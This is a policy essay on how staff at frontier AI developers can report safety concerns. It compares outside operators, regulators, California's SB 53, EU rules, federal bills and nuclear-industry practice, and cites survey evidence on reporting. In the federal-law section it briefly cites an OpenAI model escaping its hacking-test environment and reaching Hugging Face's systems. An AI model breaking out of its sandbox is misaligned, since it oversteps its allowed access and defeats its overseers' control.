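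An operator without access can also ask a precise question and insist on a written answer. An executive asked how many attempts the testers allowed can't easily reply only that the test was thorough. If the operator doubts the answer, it can pass the answer to the outside auditors whom the largest developers have agreed to hire, provided that the auditors have access to the logs.

The need for secrecy is a more serious objection. A report might describe an unreleased model, or quote the part of a model's answer that would help someone make a pathogen. An operator serving several developers would hold sensitive material about all of them, so thieves would have good reason to target it.

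The operator can avoid collecting most of that material. A reporter can explain why a biological test was weak by citing the number of attempts and the missing software tools, neither of which is dangerous to know. Reporters could refer to an internal document by its title without sharing its contents. The operator could also delete its files when a case closes, though this would make it harder to notice that two reports a year apart described the same fault.

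*Launching Third Opinion* also argues that people with no safe way to check a concern may leak it publicly just to find out whether it is serious. The point is fair, though AIWI has an interest in making it. A company should compare the risk of a leak from the operator with the risk of a leak to a newspaper.

### The evaluator contacts an outsider

The evaluator with twelve days left has already told her manager that the biological test was too weak. If she files an anonymous report through a vendor and it goes to the executive who approved the release, the executive could identify her just by asking the manager whether anyone has complained about the test.

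She could ask Third Opinion, without revealing anything about her employer, how many attempts and which tools a model should get before a low score on a biological test is reassuring. But if the answers took three weeks, as in Tom's case, they would arrive nine days after the release. AIWI says it can try to speed up urgent questions. An answer within a week would leave her five days to use it.

An operator like CIRAS could do more for an employee if her employer had agreed in advance to answer questions about a forthcoming release within three days and copy the chair of the board's safety committee. On the first day, an analyst would talk to her and learn that her manager already knew her views. The analyst could warn her that a report about the biological test would point to her as the source, and suggest asking more broadly how many attempts and which tools the testers gave the model in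 each safety test for the release.

The company would have to describe the biological test along with the others, without being told which one had prompted the question. By the fifth day the chair could see that the biological test was much weaker than the rest, and would still have a week to ask why. The operator couldn't delay the release. If the chair didn't read the answer closely, the executive could go ahead.

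## The case for a channel that leads to a regulator

A regulator-facing channel lets staff report directly to a public authority with legal power over the company, usually alongside any channel the company runs itself. That authority doesn't depend on an outside operator or the company's directors. An outside operator can press the company for an answer but can't stop a release. Directors can stop one, but they may have approved it themselves or be unwilling to overrule a popular chief executive.

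### When the whole leadership is the problem

Suppose a developer's senior executives know that a model failed a test for weapons knowledge but announce that it passed, and persuade the directors to say nothing until the company has raised more money. An employee who reported this to compliance staff would be telling people who work for the executives. A board-run hotline would lead to the directors, and an outside vendor would deliver the report to one group or the other. A regulator with the right powers could demand the test logs and penalise the company for the false statement.

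Collusion among all of a company's leaders is probably rare. It is more likely that honest leaders all make the same mistake, because they have read the same reassuring summary and would all lose if a competitor launched first. A regulator's officials have no shares in the company and no launch date to meet, though a government that wants its national companies to win may also prefer not to investigate them closely.

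A regulator's decision is also harder to undo than OpenAI's 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman, which the board reversed within days. A company that dislikes a regulator's order has to obey it or go to court.

### Laws that protect only outside reports

Some laws give employees another reason to report outside the company. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, told senior managers that he suspected breaches of securities law. He said the company fired him soon afterwards. He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, but he had not reported his suspicions to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

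In February 2018, the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* that the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation did not cover Somers, because he had reported only to his employer. The act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information about a securities violation to the SEC.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act does protect internal reports of securities fraud, but on worse terms. An employee must first complain to the Department of Labor, normally within 180 days. Under Dodd-Frank, an employee can go straight to court, usually has six years to do so, and can win double back pay. An employee who follows company policy and tells a manager first therefore has the weaker protection when the company learns who is complaining.

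The ruling helps explain why the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels. An internal report can alert the people accused before the employee has any outside record of it. An employee who reports internally before learning from a lawyer which law applies may also lose the better legal claim.

This argument is weaker for AI staff than for bankers, because Dodd-Frank covers only securities law. As LawAI explains, California's SB 53 protects eligible employees whether they report inside the company or to the authorities, so they keep that act's protection if they go to a manager first. But an employee who thinks the company misled investors about its testing should talk to a lawyer before telling a manager.

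### Reporting to California's Attorney General

SB 53 gives staff two rights to report outside the company. Any employee can report a violation of the act to a government agency if they have reasonable cause to believe it occurred. LawAI's examples include a misleading public statement about catastrophic risk, a failure to follow the safety framework, and a failure to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Covered employees, broadly those whose job is to manage such risks, can also report a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General or "a federal authority", even if nobody has broken a law. "A federal authority" may not include members of Congress.

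A channel that leads to a regulator works reasonably well for reporting a rule breach. The Attorney General can compare what the company did with what it promised in its framework and seek a penalty. If the company retaliates, the employee can ask a court for a quick order to stop it, and the act makes it easier to prove that the punishment was connected to the report.

The law handles safety judgements less well. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently be too small to report, and that a model likely to kill hundreds of people in separate incidents might not qualify either. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, covers significant danger to a single person. Even when a danger qualifies and an engineer has a protected right to report it, California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law.

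The act also sets no rule of anonymity or confidentiality for reports to the Attorney General, even though it requires the company's own channel to accept anonymous reports. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, notes that the act mentions employee confidentiality only where it limits what the Attorney General may publish. She also criticises it for not specifying back pay or damages for someone who wins a retaliation case. The state can fine a company $10,000 for retaliating, a trivial sum for a large developer.

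Some of the best-placed witnesses have no protection. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the governor commissioned, named whistleblower protections and legal shelter for outside evaluators as ways to make the industry more transparent. According to Ganz and Koch in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, legislators cut the protections for outside evaluators at the last minute. A testing firm that thinks a developer has ignored its warning may be barred by contract from telling anyone. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, also blames late amendments for narrowing who is eligible for protection.

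### Reporting to the EU AI Office

The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened a reporting tool in November 2025. Staff at AI companies can use it anonymously, and the office can send them questions and updates through it without learning who they are. California does not promise two-way anonymous reporting to a regulator.

When the tool opened, the law did not specifically protect people who reported breaches of the AI Act, but the EU Whistleblowing Directive has protected them since August 2026. Workers can report to an authority without first reporting to their employer, and those who report to an EU body have the same protection as those who report to a national one. The Directive also covers contractors and former staff. National authorities have much the same deadlines as companies, but can take six months to give feedback if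 the case justifies it. Those deadlines do not apply to the AI Office.

Although the Directive protects only reports of breaches, the AI Act turns some safety judgements into legal questions. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them using methods that reflect "the state of the art". A biological test that gave the model few attempts and no tools could fall short of that standard even if the company's own framework set no minimum. Reporting such a test may therefore count as reporting a breach for an employee in Paris, but only as expressing an opinion for a colleague in San Francisco under California law.

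The colleague in San Francisco could use the European tool too. Ganz and Koch expect some US insiders to do so if no American agency has comparable expertise. But the Directive would be of little use to someone who worked under a Californian contract and was fired by their Californian employer. California's general whistleblower law protects reports to "a government or law enforcement agency", and it is unclear whether a foreign agency counts.

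### Federal law and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act

No US federal law specifically protects AI staff who report dangers. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap with an incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of the environment where its hacking skills were being tested and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had warned a government body beforehand. Federal employees are protected when they report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but most protections for private-sector workers cover only particular kinds of wrongdoing.

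One exception that could help some AI staff is a federal statute protecting employees of government contractors who report such a danger to certain recipients, including Congress, an agency's inspector general and the company's own investigators. Several developers have sold their models to the government, but a court might still ask how closely the danger has to relate to the government's contract. Newsroom America lists the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026 among the bills on the House floor schedule for November 30.

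The main proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report an "AI violation" or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. A violation could be a breach of federal law or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Staff could report to a regulator, law enforcement, Congress, their supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate.

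An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days. An employee who won would get the job back, double back pay and legal costs. No employment contract could waive these rights or force the employee into private arbitration.

For safety judgements, the bill would be a large improvement on California's law because it has no death toll or billion-dollar threshold. An employee would still need a reasonable belief in a specific danger, so a general worry about the pace of testing might not be enough. AIWI found that the bill meets most of the requirements for strong legislation but could leave out evaluators contracted to test frontier models and employees who report violations of state AI law. The second gap matters because developers' duty to follow their safety frameworks currently comes from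 state laws such as SB 53.

The bill would protect people who report, but it would not create a system for receiving their reports. It names no lead agency for AI risks, so a protected employee could still have trouble working out whom to contact. It also does not require anyone to acknowledge a report or investigate the danger within a set time.

Congress has been slow to act on the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists the National Whistleblower Center among 22 groups that urged the committee responsible for the bill to support it. The bill was referred to that committee in May 2025, and Legisletter's *S. 1792* showed no further action as of June 2026. That same month, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the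 proposal's best chance of a vote. Either measure will lapse if Congress has not passed it by early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to start again in the new Congress.

Other bills overlap with Grassley's. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft, would turn leading state rules against retaliation into national ones, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. In exchange, it would restrict state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the draft's core became a formal bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. In October, three House members introduced a broader bill to protect staff who disclose wrongdoing at any workplace under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, according to *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan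 Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky.

### The White House accord and the SAFE AI Act

Two other federal initiatives could let outsiders hear from staff. In September 2026 six companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Stan reports that standards for the controls and reviews by the companies' boards are due in January 2027. None of these gives staff a route to a public authority, though the standards could still include one. For example, they could require each company to tell its staff how to reach the outside auditor in confidence, and require the auditor to pass serious concerns to the government.

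Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. A company could use such a clause to promise not to punish people who talk to the auditor, but the accord alone would not give a fired employee the right to sue.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Two rival bills, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, would rely on independent organisations to do the testing.

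*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors' summary of the draft, emphasises safety frameworks, incident reporting and transparency but doesn't mention a way for staff to report concerns. Federal evaluators working in the building would probably create an informal one anyway, since an engineer could tell them over coffee which test to look at. In California, a covered employee could argue that a federal evaluator is "a federal authority" under SB 53. Elsewhere the engineer might have no protection, which is a good reason to combine the draft with Grassley's bill. Most of the draft's measures would also take 18 months to start.

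### How nuclear plants combine the two routes

Many US nuclear plants run an employee concerns programme, an office outside the normal management line where workers can raise safety problems. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) encourages these programmes but doesn't run them, and workers don't have to use them first. Each plant must display a notice explaining how to contact the NRC. The NRC has also stationed its own inspectors at every operating plant for decades, so a worker can report a problem to someone they see every day.

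The NRC calls such a report an allegation and usually handles it as follows.

1. Staff write down the concern and send it to a review board of managers and specialists, which normally meets within 30 days, or much sooner if the danger is urgent.
2. The board decides whether NRC inspectors should look into the concern or whether the company should investigate and report back.
3. Before involving the company, staff consider whether doing so could expose the worker, and whether the managers who would respond are the ones the worker has accused.
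4. If the company investigates, NRC staff assess its answer and can inspect the plant to check it.
5. The NRC writes to the worker with its conclusions.

In the 2010s the NRC typically received several hundred allegations a year, from about 100 reactors and many other users of nuclear material. It aimed to resolve most technical ones within about six months. The number of allegations can't show how well the plants' own programmes work, because a fall could mean that managers are fixing more problems or that workers have given up on reporting them.

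The second and third steps are especially useful for AI. The regulator receives and sorts the report, but it can leave the investigation to people who know the plant if it judges them fit to handle that case. An AI regulator could ask a developer's internal audit team to check a test log, and keep the request from the executive who approved the test.

The NRC also inspects the internal channel. About every two years, inspectors examine how each plant finds and fixes its problems, and they ask workers whether they would feel free to raise a concern. If workers seem afraid, the NRC can send the company a formal letter demanding an explanation, as it did in 2016 to the Tennessee Valley Authority about reactor operators at its Watts Bar plant. No US authority can do the same at an AI developer. California's Attorney General can enforce the duty to have a channel, but nobody routinely asks engineers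 on site whether they trust it.

The comparison with nuclear power has limits. A nuclear plant needs a licence, and operators and inspectors can check most of its equipment against written specifications. Nobody has a specification for how hard an evaluator should push a model before trusting a low score. The NRC also had around 2,800 staff in 2024 to oversee a technology that changes slowly.

### Whether officials could judge a report

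AI agencies are starting with far fewer experts. Ganz and Koch cite an AIWI survey of staff at frontier developers in which every respondent was "Not Confident At All" or "Not Very Confident" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. People who answer a whistleblowing group's survey may be more worried than their colleagues, but that alone can't easily explain a unanimous result. Technical employees have little reason to risk their careers explaining a flawed evaluation to officials who have never seen an evaluation.

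California has begun to respond. Ganz and Koch reported that the Attorney General's office had announced it was hiring an AI expert. A researcher who contributed to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, has since joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports. The report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. Other contributors to the report have gone to Anthropic and OpenAI, which shows how hard it will be for the state to keep such people.

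Officials can be useful without knowing as much as a developer's experts. Like an outside operator, they can ask precise questions about a test. They can also compare the answers with another developer's practice and hire an outside biologist if the two differ. To do this, they need a budget, the power to demand answers, and someone who knows which questions to ask. LawAI doubts that the Office of Emergency Services has clear power to make companies change their behaviour.

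### Whether reports would come too late

Many people try to resolve a problem at work before they contact an authority. Most of those who reported to CIRAS, the British transport scheme, had done so. If an engineer waits for a manager and then for compliance before writing to a regulator, the model may already be on sale. The regulator then has to learn about the model from scratch, while the company can truthfully say that its own experts have considered the concern.

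Someone who goes to a regulator first avoids that delay but may cause another. The company will probably involve lawyers as soon as the regulator calls, and it may tell engineers who would have rerun a test at a colleague's request to say nothing until the lawyers have reviewed the matter. A regulator is therefore a bad first choice for an honest mistake that a colleague could fix in an afternoon.

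The SEC's reward scheme partly solves this problem. The SEC pays 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects to people whose information leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC uses the date of the internal report, so the employee doesn't lose priority for a reward to a colleague who goes to the SEC in the meantime. But under *Digital Realty*, Dodd-Frank doesn't protect the employee from retaliation until they report to the SEC.

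An AI law could protect both steps and set a much shorter period. For example, an employee could file a sealed, dated notice with the regulator the same day they report internally, and the regulator could open it if the company did not answer within three days. The company would have a chance to fix the problem, and the employee would have proof of what the company knew and when.

### How outside enforcement changes internal channels

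A regulator can improve an internal channel even for staff who never contact the regulator. Managers have a reason to answer a concern when they know it may reach the regulator if they don't. Ganz and Koch write that research shows companies improve their internal reporting policies when regulators take whistleblower protection seriously.

In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a confidentiality statement that it had made witnesses in internal investigations sign. The statement threatened them with discipline if they discussed the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC acted without identifying anyone the statement had silenced, and KBR changed the wording to make clear that staff could go to the authorities. Because the fine was small and the case concerned a document, it is good evidence that enforcement changes policies but weak evidence that it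 changes how managers behave.

The Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut is a stronger example. In the early 1990s an engineer, George Galatis, objected to the way the plant moved spent fuel. He tried for a long time to persuade the company before he went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had inspectors at the plant but had not stopped the practice. After his case became a national scandal in 1996, the NRC ordered the company to write a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and to hire an independent third party to oversee it. The plant's reactors were already shut down, and to restart them and sell electricity again, the company had to convince the NRC that workers could speak up.

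Millstone supports both sides of the argument. A regulator on site missed or tolerated a problem that an employee could see, and acted firmly only after publicity. But once it acted, it forced changes to the internal channel that the company had not made on its own. Much of its leverage came from the threat of keeping a reactor shut, and no US agency has yet used a comparable power over an AI developer specifically to fix its reporting channel.

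The early evidence from AI is mixed. OpenAI published its fuller reporting policy in the month SB 53's duties took effect, which suggests the law had some influence, but the policy doesn't commit the company to the monthly updates the law requires. Unless somebody checks, a company may rewrite its policy in response to a law and still leave out some of what the law requires.

External reporting could also make companies more secretive. A developer that fears a report to the Attorney General might tell fewer people about a failed test. But LawAI notes that companies also have a reason to keep staff informed, at least about critical safety incidents, because staff who don't know that the company has already told the state about an incident may report it themselves.

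### The evaluator considers the authorities

The evaluator with twelve days left could write to California's Attorney General on the first day. A pathogen could plausibly kill more than 50 people, so the death threshold is less of an obstacle for her than for most of her colleagues. But her doubts about the test may not give her reasonable cause to believe there is a danger. So if her employer found out and punished her, a court might decide that the act didn't protect her.

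The Attorney General's office would have no deadline for replying and no clear power to delay the release. It might do more good by sending the company a letter asking how it had tested the model for biological risks. The letter would go to the company's lawyers, who might prefer another week of testing to signing an answer that looked bad later.

She may have a better argument about what the company plans to publish. SB 53 requires a developer to summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks when it releases a new frontier model, and forbids materially misleading statements about those risks. If the company presents the low score as good evidence of safety and leaves out the limits of the test, it may break the law. She can't report that breach before it happens, but she can warn compliance staff about it in writing. Her concern would then be a legal problem for the company, and compliance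 staff would find it much harder to close the matter by confirming that the right executive had made the decision.

She could also report through the AI Office's tool, since the weak test may not meet the European standard if the company plans to offer the model in Europe. The office might understand her point faster than a state lawyer would. But she has a California contract, and she would be taking the risk of reporting without the Directive's protection.

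If the SAFE AI Act's evaluators already worked in her building, she could speak to one on the first day. By the third day, the evaluator could have read the test logs and asked the company for a stronger test, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release if the danger seemed serious enough. This would be her best chance of a delay, unless the evaluator had already accepted the biological test. In that case, she would be asking an official to admit a mistake, much as she would have asked the executive to.

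## Which channels employees trust and use

Most employees who report a problem at work take it to their manager, whatever formal channel the company provides. Many who notice a problem tell nobody. Who owns the formal channel therefore matters mainly to people who would go past their manager, and to people who stay silent but might speak up if they trusted the owner.

### How many people report what they see

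Surveys differ widely on how many employees report misconduct they witness. In 2023 the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), a US association for compliance professionals, surveyed more than 2,800 employees of American companies. Of those who observed misconduct, 64% reported it, down from 71% in 2020 and 75% in 2017 (ECI, 2025). Deloitte, which sells compliance advice, sponsored the report.

Kemp, in *Most Unethical Behavior Goes Unreported and Unresolved*, gives a much lower figure from the polling company Gallup. In May 2024 Gallup surveyed 21,543 US employees, and only 43% of those with first-hand knowledge of unethical behaviour said they had reported it. Gallup sells management advice, so its conclusion that companies need better managers deserves some caution. But the sample is large and nationally representative, so 43% is probably the best single estimate for US workers.

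Ethisphere's *2024 Ethical Culture Report* gives the share as 50%. Ethisphere measures ethical culture for paying clients, and it collected its data from nearly two million employees at hundreds of organisations between April 2020 and March 2024. adobo magazine reports 79% from a survey by LRN, which sells ethics training.

Some of the disagreement probably arises because people count different things as misconduct. In ECI's survey, 46% of respondents had observed misconduct, compared with 23% in Gallup's and 5% in Ethisphere's. An employee who thinks of misconduct as fraud will remember fewer incidents than one who includes a manager's insults.

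Companies that sell compliance services have a reason to make unreported misconduct look common. Ethisphere, one such company, warns that as many as 75 acts of misconduct per 1,000 employees go unreported each year. That figure includes employees who were unsure whether they had seen misconduct or declined to answer, counting them all as witnesses. The figure is about 25 per 1,000 when only those who said they had seen misconduct are counted.

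All four surveys asked about misconduct, and people may be even less likely to report a safety concern that rests on their own judgement. Someone who sees a colleague steal knows it is wrong, but an engineer who thinks a test was too weak may wonder whether she has anything to report. Even with misconduct, 19% of the witnesses in Ethisphere's survey who did not report it had been unsure it was significant enough.

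Seniority seems to help people speak up, but not reliably. In Gallup's survey, 55% of leaders and managers who knew of unethical behaviour reported it, compared with 39% of other employees. But EY's *Global Integrity Report* found that 43% of board members had kept a concern about misconduct to themselves in the previous two years, compared with 19% of employees. EY, which sells compliance advice, didn't limit these percentages to people who had seen misconduct, so directors may have had more concerns to keep quiet about. Still, the finding gives some reason to doubt that directors will press a concern once they hear it.

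### Where they take it

Ethisphere asked employees who had reported misconduct where they took it. They could choose more than one answer.

| Recipient | Share of people who reported |
|---|---|
| Immediate manager | 60% |
| Human resources representative | 36% |
| Manager's manager | 21% |
| Compliance and ethics representative | 14% |
| Compliance helpline | 11% |
| Compliance web portal | 7% |
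| Internal audit representative | 4% |
| Board of directors or one of its committees | 3% |
| Ombudsperson | 1% |

In the other surveys, people also reported most often to their manager. Half of the people in Gallup's survey who reported something went to their manager before anyone else. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their own employers, from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and employees supplied 55% of the tips. Whistleblowers who told a person instead of using a formal mechanism went most often to their direct supervisor (32%). ACFE can't tell how many people kept quiet, because its study includes only frauds that were eventually discovered.

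Few people in Ethisphere's table used an ombudsperson, partly because few companies have one. Ethisphere's *2025 Ethics & Compliance Report* (2025) puts the share at 26% of the 136 organisations whose compliance programmes it analysed, and these probably take compliance more seriously than most. The low figure for helplines is better evidence of what employees prefer, because 95% of the same organisations had a hotline maintained by a third party and 99% had a web form, yet people mostly went to someone they knew.

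Raising a safety concern with a manager on the evaluation team has the advantage that the manager already knows the background. But the manager may also have approved the test or promised the results by a certain date. If the manager rejects the concern, it may go no further, and nobody else will know that anyone raised it. Ethisphere found that 11% of witnesses who kept quiet did so partly because their leader preferred to keep issues within the team.

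A developer can limit this problem by asking managers to log safety concerns, including those they reject. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) suggests how many concerns a formal channel misses without such a log. NAVEX sells the reporting software that Anthropic has used. The report covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025, 82% of them from North America, and excludes organisations with fewer than ten reports. Of these reports, 34% came through web forms, 25% through telephone hotlines and 41% from other sources, such as conversations with managers, emails and letters.

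Organisations that logged reports from every source recorded a median of 2.36 reports per 100 employees, compared with 1.06 for those that logged only web and hotline reports. The two groups may differ in other ways, but a director who sees only hotline reports could easily be missing half of what employees have told the company.

NAVEX also recorded its highest-ever median, 1.65 reports per 100 employees across all its organisations, even though ECI's surveys show a falling share of witnesses speaking up. Both can be true because NAVEX counts reports, which can rise when employees see more misconduct or companies log more conversations, even if the typical witness is no more willing to talk. At the median rate, a developer with 3,000 employees would receive about 50 reports a year. Nearly half of the reports in NAVEX's data concern workplace conduct, such as harassment and incivility, so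 whoever sorts the developer's reports would see concerns about models only occasionally.

Employees who take a concern outside the company have usually raised it internally first. AIWI cites the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2021 report to Congress, in which three-quarters of the people who won whistleblower awards had first tried to resolve the matter internally. CIRAS found much the same among British transport workers. Both findings cover only people who eventually went outside, so they don't show how many gave up after trying internally.

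Even a channel's name may affect whether employees use it. Research by the Ethical Leadership Group, cited in Journal of Accountancy, found that lines called "Hotline" or "Alert Line" received about four calls a year per 1,000 employees, while those called "Open Line" or "Help Line" received about 23. The suggested reason is that people associate a hotline with emergencies and a help line with advice. Companies that choose a friendlier name may also be friendlier places to work, so renaming a line probably wouldn't increase calls sixfold. But an engineer who isn't sure whether a weak test is worth reporting may well prefer a line that accepts questions.

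### How much anonymity matters

Hotline vendors receive slightly more than half of their reports anonymously. The median in NAVEX's data for 2025 was 55%, and Safecall (2026), another vendor, gives 56% for its own cases. In ACFE's data, only 14% of fraud tips were anonymous.

How often people report anonymously depends a lot on the channel they use. In the median NAVEX organisation, 71% of web reports and 50% of hotline reports were anonymous, compared with only 3% of reports from other sources. Employees who speak to a manager in person can't hide who they are. In England's health service, where staff usually talk to a guardian, only about one case in eight is anonymous. People who want to hide their names choose channels that let them, so the high share of anonymous web reports doesn't mean that most employees with a concern want to be anonymous.

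Anonymity also varies with the subject of the report. Across all of NAVEX's reports, employees and others withheld their names in 43% of those about workplace civility, 30% about health and safety, and 18% about product quality and safety. The last category is the closest to a concern about a model. People may find it less threatening to report a faulty product than a bullying colleague, although a few large companies with many routine product reports could be pulling the figure down. But at a frontier developer, a complaint about a model can also be about the executive who approved it.

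Anonymity seems to work by reducing the personal harm people expect from speaking up. *An Examination of the Association Between Gender and Reporting Intentions* (Zhang, Samuels and colleagues, 2009) studied how men and women would respond to fraudulent financial reporting. The two groups differed in how much they thought an anonymous channel would reduce this harm, which helped explain the difference in their intentions to report anonymously. An anonymous channel should therefore matter most to people who have the most to lose. At an AI developer, these might include an engineer whose work visa depends on the job, or one with many unvested shares.

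Adding an anonymous channel, however, may mean losing some conversations in which an investigator could have asked follow-up questions. In *Intentions to Report Questionable Acts*, an experiment by Kaplan and Schultz, participants were less likely to say they would use named channels when an anonymous one was available. Kaplan and Schultz also found that the quality of the internal audit department generally made no difference to people's willingness to report through named channels. A developer that builds an audit team, as Schuett proposes, shouldn't assume that employees will bring it their concerns, however good the team is.

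Two-way messaging is supposed to let investigators ask anonymous reporters follow-up questions, but it works only if the reporter logs back in. In NAVEX's median organisation, people returned to the system at least once after 31% of anonymous reports, the highest rate in five years. Even at that rate, an investigator who asks an anonymous reporter a question will usually get no answer. A developer could improve its chances by asking its most important questions on the original form, such as which test the concern is about and when the company plans to release the model.

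### Asking everyone instead of waiting for a report

A field experiment in Bangladesh suggests a way to protect people who report problems without hiding their names. For *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues worked with a large clothing manufacturer to survey its workers by telephone about harassment. They recorded some workers' answers as given. For other workers, they automatically recorded a random subset of responses as complaints, whatever the workers had said. If a manager later learned that a complaint was recorded from a particular worker, that worker could truthfully say that the system might have put it there.

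When asked ordinary questions, 1.5% of workers reported physical harassment, 1.8% sexual harassment and 9.9% threatening behaviour. Random recording, which gave workers plausible deniability, raised these rates by 290%, 271% and 45%, to roughly 6%, 7% and 14%. Because real workers were answering about their own managers, these results are better evidence about fear than answers to an invented scenario.

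The company can still estimate how many people really complained. Suppose it asks 50 evaluators whether a safety test was too weak, and the software records "yes" for a random fifth of them, whatever they answer. If *p* is the share who think the test was too weak, the share recorded as "yes" should be about 0.2 + 0.8*p*. If the software records 18 complaints, or 36%, then *p* is about 20%, or ten people.

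With only six evaluators, the estimate would be nearly useless. If each had a one-in-five chance of an automatic "yes", the system would record at least one complaint about three-quarters of the time even if nobody was worried. A company could still use the method by promising to check the test logs whenever the system recorded one. It would waste some effort on good tests, but the executive could infer almost nothing from a check about whether anyone had really complained.

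An AI developer would need to apply the method with some care, because the clothing workers reported things that had happened to them, while evaluators would be giving opinions about a test. Evaluators also might not trust software their employer had written, so an outside operator could run the survey and publish the code that selects the random responses. Anthropic already asks staff to criticise its risk reports before it approves them, and the survey could be run at that point.

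### Experiments on who runs the channel

*Building a Best-in-Class Whistleblower Hotline Program*, a study from the Institute of Internal Auditors, found that internal audit helped oversee the hotline at 42% of organisations, compliance and the audit committee at 36% each, the chief executive at 14% and an external third party at 13%. These figures reflect what organisations choose, which may not be what employees prefer.

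Two experiments tested whether employees prefer an outside operator and reached opposite results. *An examination of the effects of procedural safeguards on intentions* (Kaplan, Pany and colleagues, 2009) asked people how likely they would be to report fraud through an anonymous hotline. Either an outside party ran the hotline with other strong safeguards in place, or the company ran it with weaker safeguards. Participants were more willing to use the company's hotline.

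The researchers had not expected this result, so they ran another experiment in which only the hotline's operator changed. People again preferred the hotline that the company ran. An unpopular feature in the package of safeguards is therefore unlikely to explain the preference, and participants apparently had a reason to avoid the outside operator itself.

Gao, Greenberg and Wong-On-Wing (2015), in *Whistleblowing Intentions of Lower-Level Employees*, found the reverse. In their experiment on lower-level employees, intentions to report were higher when a third party ran the channel. People are normally less likely to report wrongdoing when others who know about it could do so, perhaps because each expects someone else to act. An outside channel weakened this bystander effect.

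The reporter's rank is one plausible explanation for the disagreement. A junior employee may see everyone who runs an internal channel as an ally of the boss, while someone more senior may know those people and trust them to understand the problem. The accused person's power could also matter. An outside operator is more useful when the accused could influence an internal investigation than when the accused is a junior clerk whom any manager could discipline.

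A company's record with earlier reports may also affect which channel employees prefer. In Gallup's survey, 9% of witnesses who stayed silent cited a bad experience with an earlier report as a reason. Those people would have little reason to trust the same office again, and their colleagues may have heard what happened. Employees whose company had handled earlier reports well might reasonably prefer insiders, who can fix problems faster.

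Another possibility is that questionnaires are a poor test of protection. Participants can't lose their jobs over an imaginary fraud, so they may give too little weight to an outsider's independence while still noticing that the outsider is unfamiliar. If so, the experiments would be biased against outside operators, though this can't explain why Gao and colleagues' results favoured outside operators.

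The bystander result is the most relevant to AI developers, and it may apply even to experienced staff. Several people usually work on a safety test, so several will know if the testers gave a model too few attempts. Each could assume that someone else has already complained, or that the others' silence means the test was fine. An outside channel might help a little, but asking every evaluator directly would probably help more, because nobody could leave reporting the problem to the others.

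Neither experiment shows which of the five owners a developer should choose, because both compared an internal hotline with an external one. An internal channel could belong to compliance staff, the board or an ombudsperson, and an employee might trust one of these and fear another. The scenarios also concerned wrongdoing, whereas an engineer who disagrees with an executive about a test may care more about the recipient's technical knowledge than someone who discovered fraud would.

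### What people say and what they do

The experiments measured what people said they would do, and intentions are a poor guide to behaviour. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, points out that researchers usually ask participants to choose what they would do in an invented dilemma, then admit as a limitation that people might behave differently in real life.

In an Ethisphere survey, 93% of employees said they would report misconduct if they saw it. Of those who had seen misconduct in the previous year, 50% had reported it. The 43-point gap probably overstates how often people fail to do what they said they would, because the first figure covers all employees and the second covers only the few who witnessed something. Witnesses are more likely to work in badly run offices, where employees have better reasons to keep quiet.

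Employees also give different reasons for not reporting when the case is real. Among those who said they would be unwilling to report in future, 43% feared retaliation and 34% did not believe the company would correct the problem. Among those who had seen misconduct and said nothing, 48% gave each reason. Some of the difference again comes from comparing different people. But it looks as though employees who imagine reporting worry mainly about punishment, while those who face the choice are just as likely to think reporting would be pointless.

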